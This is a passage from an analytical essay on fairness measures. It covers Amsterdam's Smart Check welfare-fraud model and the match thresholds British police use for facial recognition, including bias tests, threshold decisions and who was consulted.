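Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of a group whose applications were in order, because both figures count the same wrongly flagged people. The base rate is the remaining proportion, whose applications were investigation-worthy. For Dutch applicants, 13.70/25.86 gives 53.0% in order and a base rate of 47.0%. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68/43.88 gives 40.3% in order and a base rate of 59.7%. The true positive rate is the correctly flagged proportion of the group (34.58% minus 13.70% for Dutch applicants) divided by the base rate.

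Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the four published measures. Smart Check flagged more of them, wrongly flagged more of them, and was 70% more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order than a Dutch applicant whose papers were also in order. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more often mistaken. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by citing the reliability of its flags, and by that standard Smart Check was biased against Dutch applicants.

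Unequal base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. In Chouldechova's identity, they alone would make the rate for non-Dutch applicants 1.67 times the rate for Dutch applicants. The model's flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, which lowers the ratio to 1.27. But the model also caught 59% of the investigation-worthy applications from non-Dutch people and only 44% of those from Dutch people, which raises the ratio to 1.70. It more often missed Dutch applicants whose papers were not in order, just as COMPAS more often missed white defendants who were arrested again.

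The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so the groups should carry that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little on the overall effect on vulnerable groups. This argument sensibly starts from the claimant's experience rather than the investigator's, but the measure the city chose makes the model look fairer than the false positive rate does. A group with many applications that merit investigation can have a low false positive share even if the model wrongly flags many of its other applications. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 26% for Dutch applicants.

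The base rates of 47% and 60% can't describe Amsterdam's claimants in general if caseworkers flagged only 7% of them. They look much more like rates in the training data, so the difference between them may partly reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate and how strictly they labelled the results.

### The reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the model on the previous year's applications, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, which matches the ratio of the false positive shares above. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

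The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' errors fell more heavily on Dutch nationals and women, the opposite of the model's bias. Selective investigation could explain why a model trained on the caseworkers' investigations didn't reproduce their bias. If caseworkers often investigated Dutch applicants without good reason, many of those files would have been labelled clean, and the model would have learned to treat features common among Dutch applicants as signs of low risk.

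To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that were in order, they did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and being worth investigating, so features that stood in for nationality became less useful for prediction. On the old data, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

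The difference in false discovery rates, however, widened considerably, as did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tested. A model cannot equalise every measure of fairness, but Lighthouse Reports overstates this theorem in claiming that a smaller gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to mean a larger gap elsewhere. The city could have narrowed the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in selection rate, false discovery rate, false positive share and false positive rate, but only by making the model nearly useless for non-Dutch applicants. If it had flagged 34.58% of each group, with 39.60% of flags wrong in both, the first three gaps would have vanished and the fourth would have shrunk. But 60.4% of flagged non-Dutch applicants would then have been investigation-worthy, compared with 59.7% of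 all non-Dutch applicants, so the model would have done hardly better than picking them at random.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias changed direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and according to the journalists it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged so many people because its threshold was too low, which is plausible because more than half the cases in its training data warranted investigation. Nobody has properly explained why the bias reversed.

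The city's own account is more favourable. On openresearch.amsterdam, its research site, the city presents the final evaluation as a partial success: the model seemed to perform better than the old method, the number of false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. These claims are hard to reconcile with the journalists' analysis, and accounts also differ on what the city could compare. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no human results from the same period to compare with the model's. The journalists' figures have weaknesses too. The city calculated them on the journalists' behalf, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran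 its analysis.

On bias, though, the journalists could be right that the figures had reversed and the city could be right that it couldn't tell whether the model discriminated, because the pilot was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, that would be 80 men. A 22% higher share among women would be 98 women. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes identically. If the model made more mistakes than this, the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of bias.

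That uncertainty was enough for Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, who told the elected city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

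Screening went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter, Groot Wassink conceded that the city could not prevent bias, since every human being has it, and announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would produce results for people nobody had suspected, which both the training data and the caseworkers' records lacked.

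### What the Participation Council asked for and what it got

Before the pilot, Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*), an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists.

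In March 2022, two months before the first test revealed bias, the council formally advised the city to abandon Smart Check. The version it saw used year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

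In response, the developers removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, cut the total number of variables, and took more care to show that they were handling personal data responsibly. They declined the council's main request, which was to stop. The city had consulted the council but had not given it a veto. In openresearch.amsterdam's account, the consultation did not include a choice of fairness measure either. Staff explained the bias analysis they had done, but the city decided to equalise false positive shares.

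The objection about democratic control proved well founded. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. That October, the regional court of audit urged the city's executive to make decisions about the fairness of algorithms itself and to discuss with the city council how certain it should be that a model was free of bias. The executive agreed in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) and promised that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. This gives politicians, but not claimants, more say in what counts as fair.

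The city thinks the Participation Council helped to end Smart Check. openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation crucial to the development phase and notes that the city councillors who settled the matter shared the Participation Council's concerns. The city's view has some merit, since the Participation Council had warned of discrimination before the city found any, and its opposition was on record when the alderman had to consider how he would defend the pilot. A few weeks before the alderman ended the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on the project, had also recommended ending it.

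The less flattering reading is that the council changed what went into the model but had no effect on whether the city kept it. De Koning said that the team could continue because the reweighted model "was fair", which suggests that good test results counted for more than the claimants' refusal. He also doubted that the council would ever have approved, because its members had such strong emotions about the benefits system. If he was right, officials were asking for advice that they were prepared to follow only if the council approved. The alderman cited the risk of bias, not the council's advice, as the reason for stopping, and the city would probably have carried on if the pilot figures had looked even. The documents support this reading better, although they cannot rule out that the council's opposition made the alderman more cautious.

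On 24 January 2024, two months after the alderman announced the end of Smart Check, the elected city council abolished the Participatieraad. The official reason given in Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) is that an evaluation had found the participation system was not working properly. The document doesn't mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is poor evidence that the two decisions were connected. For the following year, the city planned to consult organisations that represented claimants, without a regulation governing how it did so.

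Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then created a successor with six to twelve members. The executive appoints them and must explicitly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but it can still reject it. Former members of the Participation Council, including everyone who gave the advice on Smart Check, cannot join. The stated reason is that other people should have a turn.

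### Race behind nationality

The Participation Council represented people on welfare rather than racialised residents specifically. Members qualified through their connection to the benefits system, and the published accounts of the council's work do not record their ethnic backgrounds. The objections listed on openresearch.amsterdam concern age, privacy and democratic control, not race, although the council's general warning about discriminatory variables could cover it. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory.

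Racialised claimants might have wanted to say something more specific. In a letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam reported its shock at an anonymous complaint by current and former staff about racism in the welfare department. Claimants who feared racist caseworkers could reasonably have preferred a model, while those who remembered the childcare scandal could have preferred a caseworker. Nobody seems to have asked them as a group. Complaint records give little indication of what they would have said. The department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023 but did not sort them by type, and only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. The successor council's rules do at least aim for members of diverse backgrounds. *Samen voor gelijkheid* (2025), by the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism,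 goes further and calls for people who experience inequality to have more say as well as more voice.

The bias tests did not measure race directly either. The published results compare Dutch with non-Dutch nationals, and people of Western with people of non-Western nationality. According to the Algorithm Register, the city's bias analysis also covered country of birth, which is closer to origin but not the same as ethnicity. Groot Wassink explained in a 2024 letter that the welfare department does not ask applicants about their origin or record it, so that it cannot influence the decision. This also makes it harder to check whether origin influences the decision indirectly.

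Nationality is a poor substitute for membership of a racialised community. An Amsterdammer whose parents came from Morocco or Suriname may well be a Dutch citizen, and a comparison by nationality would then count her in the Dutch group. A comparison by country of birth would do the same if she was born in the Netherlands. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) point out in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that many victims of the childcare scandal were Dutch citizens with a migration background. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 Dutch applicants belonged to racialised communities, and that the model wrongly flagged 20% of them but only 10% of the other 600. The false positive share for the whole Dutch group would be 14%, close to the published figure, and a comparison by nationality would hide the twofold difference within the group. The pilot's apparent bias against Dutch nationals could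 therefore partly have been bias against racialised Dutch people, but the published figures do not show whether it was.

Before the pilot, De Zwart had written to city officials about a related problem. He said that reweighting by nationality might help migrants on average, but the model might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and such biases would be hard to detect.

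One way around the missing data is to let a statistics office do the matching. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that Statistics Netherlands had developed a method for Amsterdam that detects when ethnicity influences an algorithm's decisions, with welfare as an example. Neither the city's nor the journalists' account of Smart Check mentions the method being used.

European law has since made direct testing easier. Data on racial or ethnic origin belong to the "special categories" that EU law protects most strictly. The original AI Act let the providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them, use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. A city that built a successor to Smart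 Check could therefore rely on it whether or not the system counted as high-risk. The conditions are strict:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The organisation must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and control and document who sees them.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
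- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records must explain why it needed the data.

European data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind, according to the National Law Review. The limits protect people, but the ban on access by others means an outside auditor could not simply receive the records, so journalists would again depend on the city to run their tests. None of the conditions requires the organisation to ask the communities concerned whether they want such data used, or which groups it should compare. The wider permission also does not require the organisation to test. The AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed them for many systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

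Rotterdam shows what can happen when a city does not test its model for bias. From 2018 it used a welfare fraud model that the consulting firm Accenture had built with 315 variables. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Rotterdam's court of audit had warned that the model could pick up ethnic background through variables such as low literacy, and members of the Dutch parliament asked about this finding in Tweede Kamer (2021). When journalists later tested the model, young non-Dutch mothers with money problems and limited Dutch were among those with the highest scores.

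Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have foreseen this without sensitive data, by reading the list of variables with the history of Dutch welfare in mind. The list included language courses, neighbourhood and several indicators related to motherhood, and Dutch officials had associated single migrant mothers with welfare dependence since the 1970s. The Participation Council did something similar when it objected to year of birth. But reading the list would not have been enough in Amsterdam, because Smart Check's final 15 features included nothing as obvious as a language course. The city found the bias against non-Western nationals only when it compared Smart Check's errors by nationality.

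## Police facial recognition in Britain and the setting of match thresholds

British police identify people with facial recognition software, which estimates how alike two faces are. Someone has to set the match threshold, which is how alike the faces must be before the software reports a match to an officer. While Amsterdam's officials argued about which errors to equalise between groups, the British argument has mostly been about this threshold, because the gaps between racial groups grow or shrink as it moves. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that searches of their national database produced more false matches for some groups, including Black people. They raised the threshold, which removed much of the problem, but reversed the decision a month later.

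### How a face search works

The software converts a photograph of a face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of known people. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system ignores scores below the threshold.

In a retrospective search, police compare an image of an unknown person, for example from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with stored photographs. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system, forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month. The software returns a list of candidates, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer check by eye against the original image.

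Live scanning uses a camera, often on a van, to compare every passer-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and alerts nearby officers to possible matches. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live scanning in March 2026. Some Welsh officers can also photograph a person and run a search from a phone.

With a low threshold, police find more of the people they are looking for but also get more false matches. For face searches, the true positive rate covers only searches for people who are in the database, and the false positive rate covers only searches for people who are not, for whom any match is wrong.

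*Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini's 2018 audit of commercial face analysis software, made racial gaps in the technology's accuracy widely known. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the audit prompted the American standards agency NIST to start testing for such gaps in 2019. The audit tested products that are now years old, so its error rates don't show how the software British police use performs today.

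A British test showed how much the result of a bias audit can depend on the match threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the country's measurement institute, examined the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At 0.60, the threshold the Metropolitan Police used for live scanning, it found no statistically significant difference between groups. ID Tech Wire reported a single false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches fell disproportionately on Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A force could therefore truthfully say that its software had passed a bias test, but lose the basis for that claim by lowering the threshold a few hundredths.

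### What the laboratory found in the national database

The Home Office commissioned a test of the national database's software in winter 2023. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The collection contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not.

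| Threshold | True positive rate: white | Asian | Black | False positive rate: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
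| 0.70 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the software almost always found the right person, whatever their ethnicity. When the person was not in the database, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. An audit by race alone would have overstated the problem for Black men and understated it for Black women, much as the courts in the cases Crenshaw analysed failed to recognise discrimination against Black women.

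At 0.90, the false matches disappeared, but a new gap opened. The software found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. For Black men the rate was 83%. Missing a suspect doesn't put an innocent person at risk as a false match does, but it matters to the victim of the crime.

On these figures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Black and white people had nearly identical true positive rates, and the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false positive rates. But the test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas police often have only a poor CCTV image. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection, and each extra photograph adds another chance of a false match. False positive rates in real searches could therefore be much higher at the same threshold.

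Raising the match threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the difference between the Black and white false positive rates from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but increases the ratio between them from about 4 to well over 100. The difference matters more to someone who fears being wrongly matched, because far fewer people of any group are falsely matched at 0.80. The ratio is also less reliable here, since the white rate of 0.04% at 0.80 has a standard error of the same size. The gap itself is not in doubt, as the laboratory put the probability of differences this large arising by chance at less than one in a thousand.

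The laboratory counted a system as equitable if its performance did not vary between groups, if the variation was not statistically significant, or if the variation made no practical difference to the people concerned. The significance test is awkward because a system is more likely to pass if the tester recruits fewer volunteers. The test of practical difference is closer to what people care about, but somebody has to judge what is practical, and the laboratory left the effect of human checks out of its assessment.

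It also chose which ethnic groups to compare. Using the Metropolitan Police's ethnicity codes, it analysed results for Asian, Black and white people because they are the largest groups in the population and in arrest records. It reported no separate results for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

A false match puts at risk a stranger in the database who looks like the suspect. This stranger usually belongs to the same group as the suspect, so the number of wrong candidates from each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70, using arrest figures to approximate the mix of suspects. White people made up about 82% of the arrests but only 43% of the wrong top candidates. Black people made up 10% of the arrests and 25% of the wrong top candidates, and Asian people made up 8% and 31%.

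The laboratory pointed out that the mix of suspects can matter more than the software's bias. Black women were 37% of wrong top candidates when it searched equally for every group, and 9% when it searched for each group in proportion to arrests. Neither calculation covers how people got into the database. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, reported that the database includes many people who were never charged with a crime.

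### The stricter threshold and its reversal

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the police response to evidence of bias from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council. In September 2024, long before the public knew, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that false matches were more common in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

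The council acknowledged in its documents that the change greatly reduced the bias, but objected to its "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". This is a serious objection, because police often search when they have a face and no name, and a missed match can leave a violent offender free to attack someone else. The Home Office stresses that a match is intelligence rather than evidence, that two people check it by eye, and that investigators must look for corroboration before they act. If those checks work, a false match takes some of an officer's time but does not harm the person wrongly matched, so it is reasonable to accept many false matches to get one correct one. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

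However, the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how much the police lost, because it counts possible matches, not correct ones. If the higher threshold was 0.90 and police images were as clear as the laboratory's, 14 results per 100 searches would mean that about 15 of the 100 suspects were in the database, and around 41 of the 56 results at the old setting would have contained only the wrong people. If the police images were blurred, correct matches would have scored lower too, and the stricter threshold could have removed many good leads. To find out, the police would have had to count how many of the lost leads had identified the right person. The complaint that searches "returned results of limited benefit" doesn't include that count.

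Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether facial recognition becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. His point applies most strongly to how the police chiefs made their decision. They had evidence that one setting exposed Black and Asian people to more false matches. They weighed that evidence against complaints from their own officers, while the people in the database had no one to complain on their behalf.

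The defence also relies heavily on the human check, but the software picks the closest lookalikes out of millions of faces, so its wrong candidates are the ones a person will find hardest to reject. In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on how the checks work. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, some acted without enough corroboration, and in a small number of cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found officers searching with blurred images or images containing several faces, and forces keeping custody photographs that they should have deleted.

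These findings weaken the argument that human review makes the bias harmless, although they do not show how often human review fails. The absence of reported wrongful arrests was only weak evidence for that argument, because nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of the inspection, says that police do not always log their searches. A person who became a suspect through a false match might never find out about the match. At least one wrongful arrest has since come to light. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, 100 miles away, after retrospective software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

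The same inspectorate had helped increase the number of searches. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Its two reports are compatible, since a useful tool can have poor safeguards. But the safeguards were supposed to be in place already when it gave that advice.

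The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but two figures are hard to reconcile with a strict one. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, overall true positive rates reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the large gaps in false positive rates appear. CaraComp also cites the inspectorate's figure that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, up from 56% before the temporary change. Better images or a larger database could explain part of that rise.

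### Who did not know

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, found out only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

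Some of the officials who oversee police forces for the public made the same complaint. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners that the failures had been known for some time but "were not shared with those communities affected, nor with leading sector stakeholders". They thought it "more by luck than design" that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires timely publication of research, and asked the Home Office to consider how it would keep regulators informed. He did not say outright whether he had known about the failures.

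Black and Asian people in Britain, the racialised communities with the highest false positive rates, were therefore not told that the stricter threshold existed or why. They had less information than Amsterdam's Participation Council, which knew what it was objecting to. Without that information, they could not have argued for the stricter threshold during the month it was in force.

### The two tests in Essex

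Essex Police handled evidence of bias more openly. It had used live facial recognition regularly since August 2024 and commissioned two independent studies of its software, from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. The Cambridge researchers sent 188 volunteers past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in use. The system recognised about half of the people on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups.

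An offender on the watchlist who walks past the cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black. People usually picture biased face recognition as the opposite, software that cannot tell Black faces apart. The police can reasonably call a high true positive rate accuracy, since everyone on the watchlist is someone they want to find. The criminologist Matt Bland, who co-wrote the study, considered the disparity from the wanted person's side and thought it warranted further investigation.

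Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people with outstanding warrants pass a van, and the system spots 60 of the Black people but only 45 of the white people. All 60 Black people are correctly identified, but 15 more white people than Black people avoid arrest, so enforcement falls unequally on people who are equally liable to it. Similarly, COMPAS missed more white defendants and Smart Check missed more Dutch applicants. Essex also puts missing and vulnerable people on its watchlists, and for them a higher true positive rate is an advantage. Whether the gap favours or harms Black people therefore depends on why each person is on the list.

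The disparity between groups has no easy remedy. With a higher threshold for everyone, the system would miss more wanted people in every group, and the gap might remain. Separate thresholds for each group could close it, but the system would then have to estimate the race of every passer-by. Improving the software's recognition of other groups would avoid both problems. Essex Police asked its supplier to work on the disparity, and the supplier says it has reduced the gap.

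The laboratory's study came out three months after the Cambridge one. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63 were not statistically significant. (This software uses a different scale, so a 55 here is unrelated to the 0.90 or 0.80 of the national database.) But Wilding and Booth report that the laboratory also found Black men the most likely to be correctly matched and white men the least. The two studies therefore found a gap in the same direction but reached different conclusions about whether chance could explain it. Their methods also differed, as Cambridge used live cameras on a street and the laboratory reused footage from its 2022 tests. The laboratory's result is a reason to doubt the size of the gap, but it does not prove that no gap exists.

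False matches were much rarer in the Cambridge study, which recorded only six. Four of them involved Black people, who were a quarter of the participants. The researchers wrote that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If false matches struck participants at random, four or more out of six would involve Black people about 4% of the time, so the remark is defensible. But if only three had involved Black people, the corresponding probability would have been 17%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the Black share of false matches runs from 22% to 96%, which includes both the 25% expected from an unbiased system and an extreme bias. The study also compared men with women, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that one will look unusual by chance.

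Six cases justify a larger test but little more, and they certainly don't show that the software is unbiased. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is a generous reading of what the Cambridge researchers wrote.

The force stopped using live scanning after it received the Cambridge results. The public learned of the pause from the ICO in March 2026. During the pause, Essex consulted its supplier, the police lead on facial recognition, Police Chief Scientific Adviser Paul Taylor, and the Essex Data Ethics Committee, an independent advisory body. Taylor advised against a threshold below 50 unless the need was exceptional, and against one above 55 because the system might then miss dangerous offenders. He said the force could lower the threshold to 51, but that 1.7% more identifications might not be worth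 0.23% more false alarms.

These two percentages are hard to compare, because a crowd contains far more passers-by than wanted people. If one is a share of wanted people and the other a share of passers-by, and ten people in a crowd of 10,000 are on the watchlist, the lower setting would find one more wanted person in about every six such crowds and cause 23 more false alarms in each crowd. Taylor's caution looks well founded on this reading.

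Essex Police decided to resume using facial recognition at a threshold of 55. It said it had adopted the ethics committee's recommendations, which included not favouring one study over the other, and that it would keep monitoring the results. Its account of the decision lists a supplier, scientists, police and ethicists, but no organisation that represents Black residents of Essex. The ethics committee could advise the force but had no veto.

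The force also reported that its past deployments showed no disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. This is useful for understanding how officers respond to alerts, but it can't test the Cambridge finding. Testing whether cameras miss more wanted white people than wanted Black people requires knowing how many of each walked past unnoticed, which nobody knows outside an experiment. Essex also doesn't routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, saying that it compiles them from crime data and intelligence rather than personal characteristics. Amsterdam's welfare department gave a similar reason for not recording origin. In both cases, the missing data make the results harder to check.

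### Who is on the watchlist and who walks past the camera

A match threshold cannot correct a biased choice of whom to look for. The unequal policing that can distort the arrest data behind COMPAS can also put more Black people in custody photographs and on watchlists, and software with equal error rates will reproduce the imbalance. Of the 962 people whom the Metropolitan Police arrested using live facial recognition in a year, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force itself, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. A court warrant gives some assurance that someone outside the police thought the search justified, but courts mostly deal with people whom the police have already chosen to pursue.

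The choice is most visible when an officer decides whose face to check. Bot Mutiny, again drawing on the Guardian, reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom South Wales Police selected for phone-based searches in 2025, but only about 7% of the population. Per head, they were roughly four times as likely as white people to have their face checked. The police might answer that the population is the wrong comparison because officers meet a different mix of people on patrol. That may explain some of the difference, but the mix depends on where officers patrol.

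The location of live cameras also matters, because a false positive rate that is equal for every group still produces more false alerts in the groups that pass the cameras most often. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, which led to 173 arrests, and the use of the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture. Police at the carnival stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Protecting people at the carnival is a good reason to look for sex offenders, but the people protected, including many Black Londoners, also have their faces scanned.

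POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a false discovery rate of about 0.5%, and that only 0.0003% of scans led to a false alert. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects to the number of people scanned, which was more than three million in London in a year, or over 3,000 for each arrest. A low error rate does not address the concerns of people who consider the scan itself an intrusion.

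Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says police detained him for 30 minutes after a false facial recognition alert while he proved who he was. He took the Metropolitan Police to court, and the force has since won a judicial review. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the force's policy complies with human rights law and contains clear and effective safeguards. The ruling settles whether the force may scan crowds under this policy, but not which errors it should tolerate.

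In August 2026 the ICO published audits of how five police forces govern the technology. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the forces accepted, at least in part, all 107 recommendations, which included checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias. Such an audit can make a force test its software and document the result, but it does not set a limit on the acceptable gap between groups.

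### What the public was asked

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, with extra invitations for ethnic minorities. Police use was supported by 64% of respondents and opposed by 11%. White respondents were significantly more likely than others to support it, and Black respondents significantly more likely to oppose it. Support was 81% among those who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. About half of respondents worried about false identification, and a fifth worried about bias.

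The survey is good evidence that most people accept the technology in principle, and the government can justifiably rely on it for that, but it is poor evidence that they accept the current settings. When respondents answered in January 2025, police chiefs already knew about the bias and had reversed the stricter threshold, but the public did not find out for almost another eleven months. The researchers consulted the Home Office, police bodies and an ethics group on the questions, and the topics they list do not include how many false matches people would accept to catch one more suspect. With 207 Black respondents, the survey could detect a difference in attitudes but could not have revealed much about the reasons for it.

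*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports the ICO's own research, in which people named accuracy (53%), officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%) as the most important factors in regulating facial recognition. But accuracy and safeguards against bias can require different match thresholds.

A public consultation on a new law opened on 4 December 2025, the day the laboratory's results came out, and ran until 12 February 2026. The government's response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), says that the government also held a dialogue with under-represented groups and considered the survey. The dialogue went further than anything the police did in 2024, since it sought out people an open consultation tends to miss. But the government listened to these groups alongside police, academics and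 regulators, and kept the power to decide.

### Who will set the threshold

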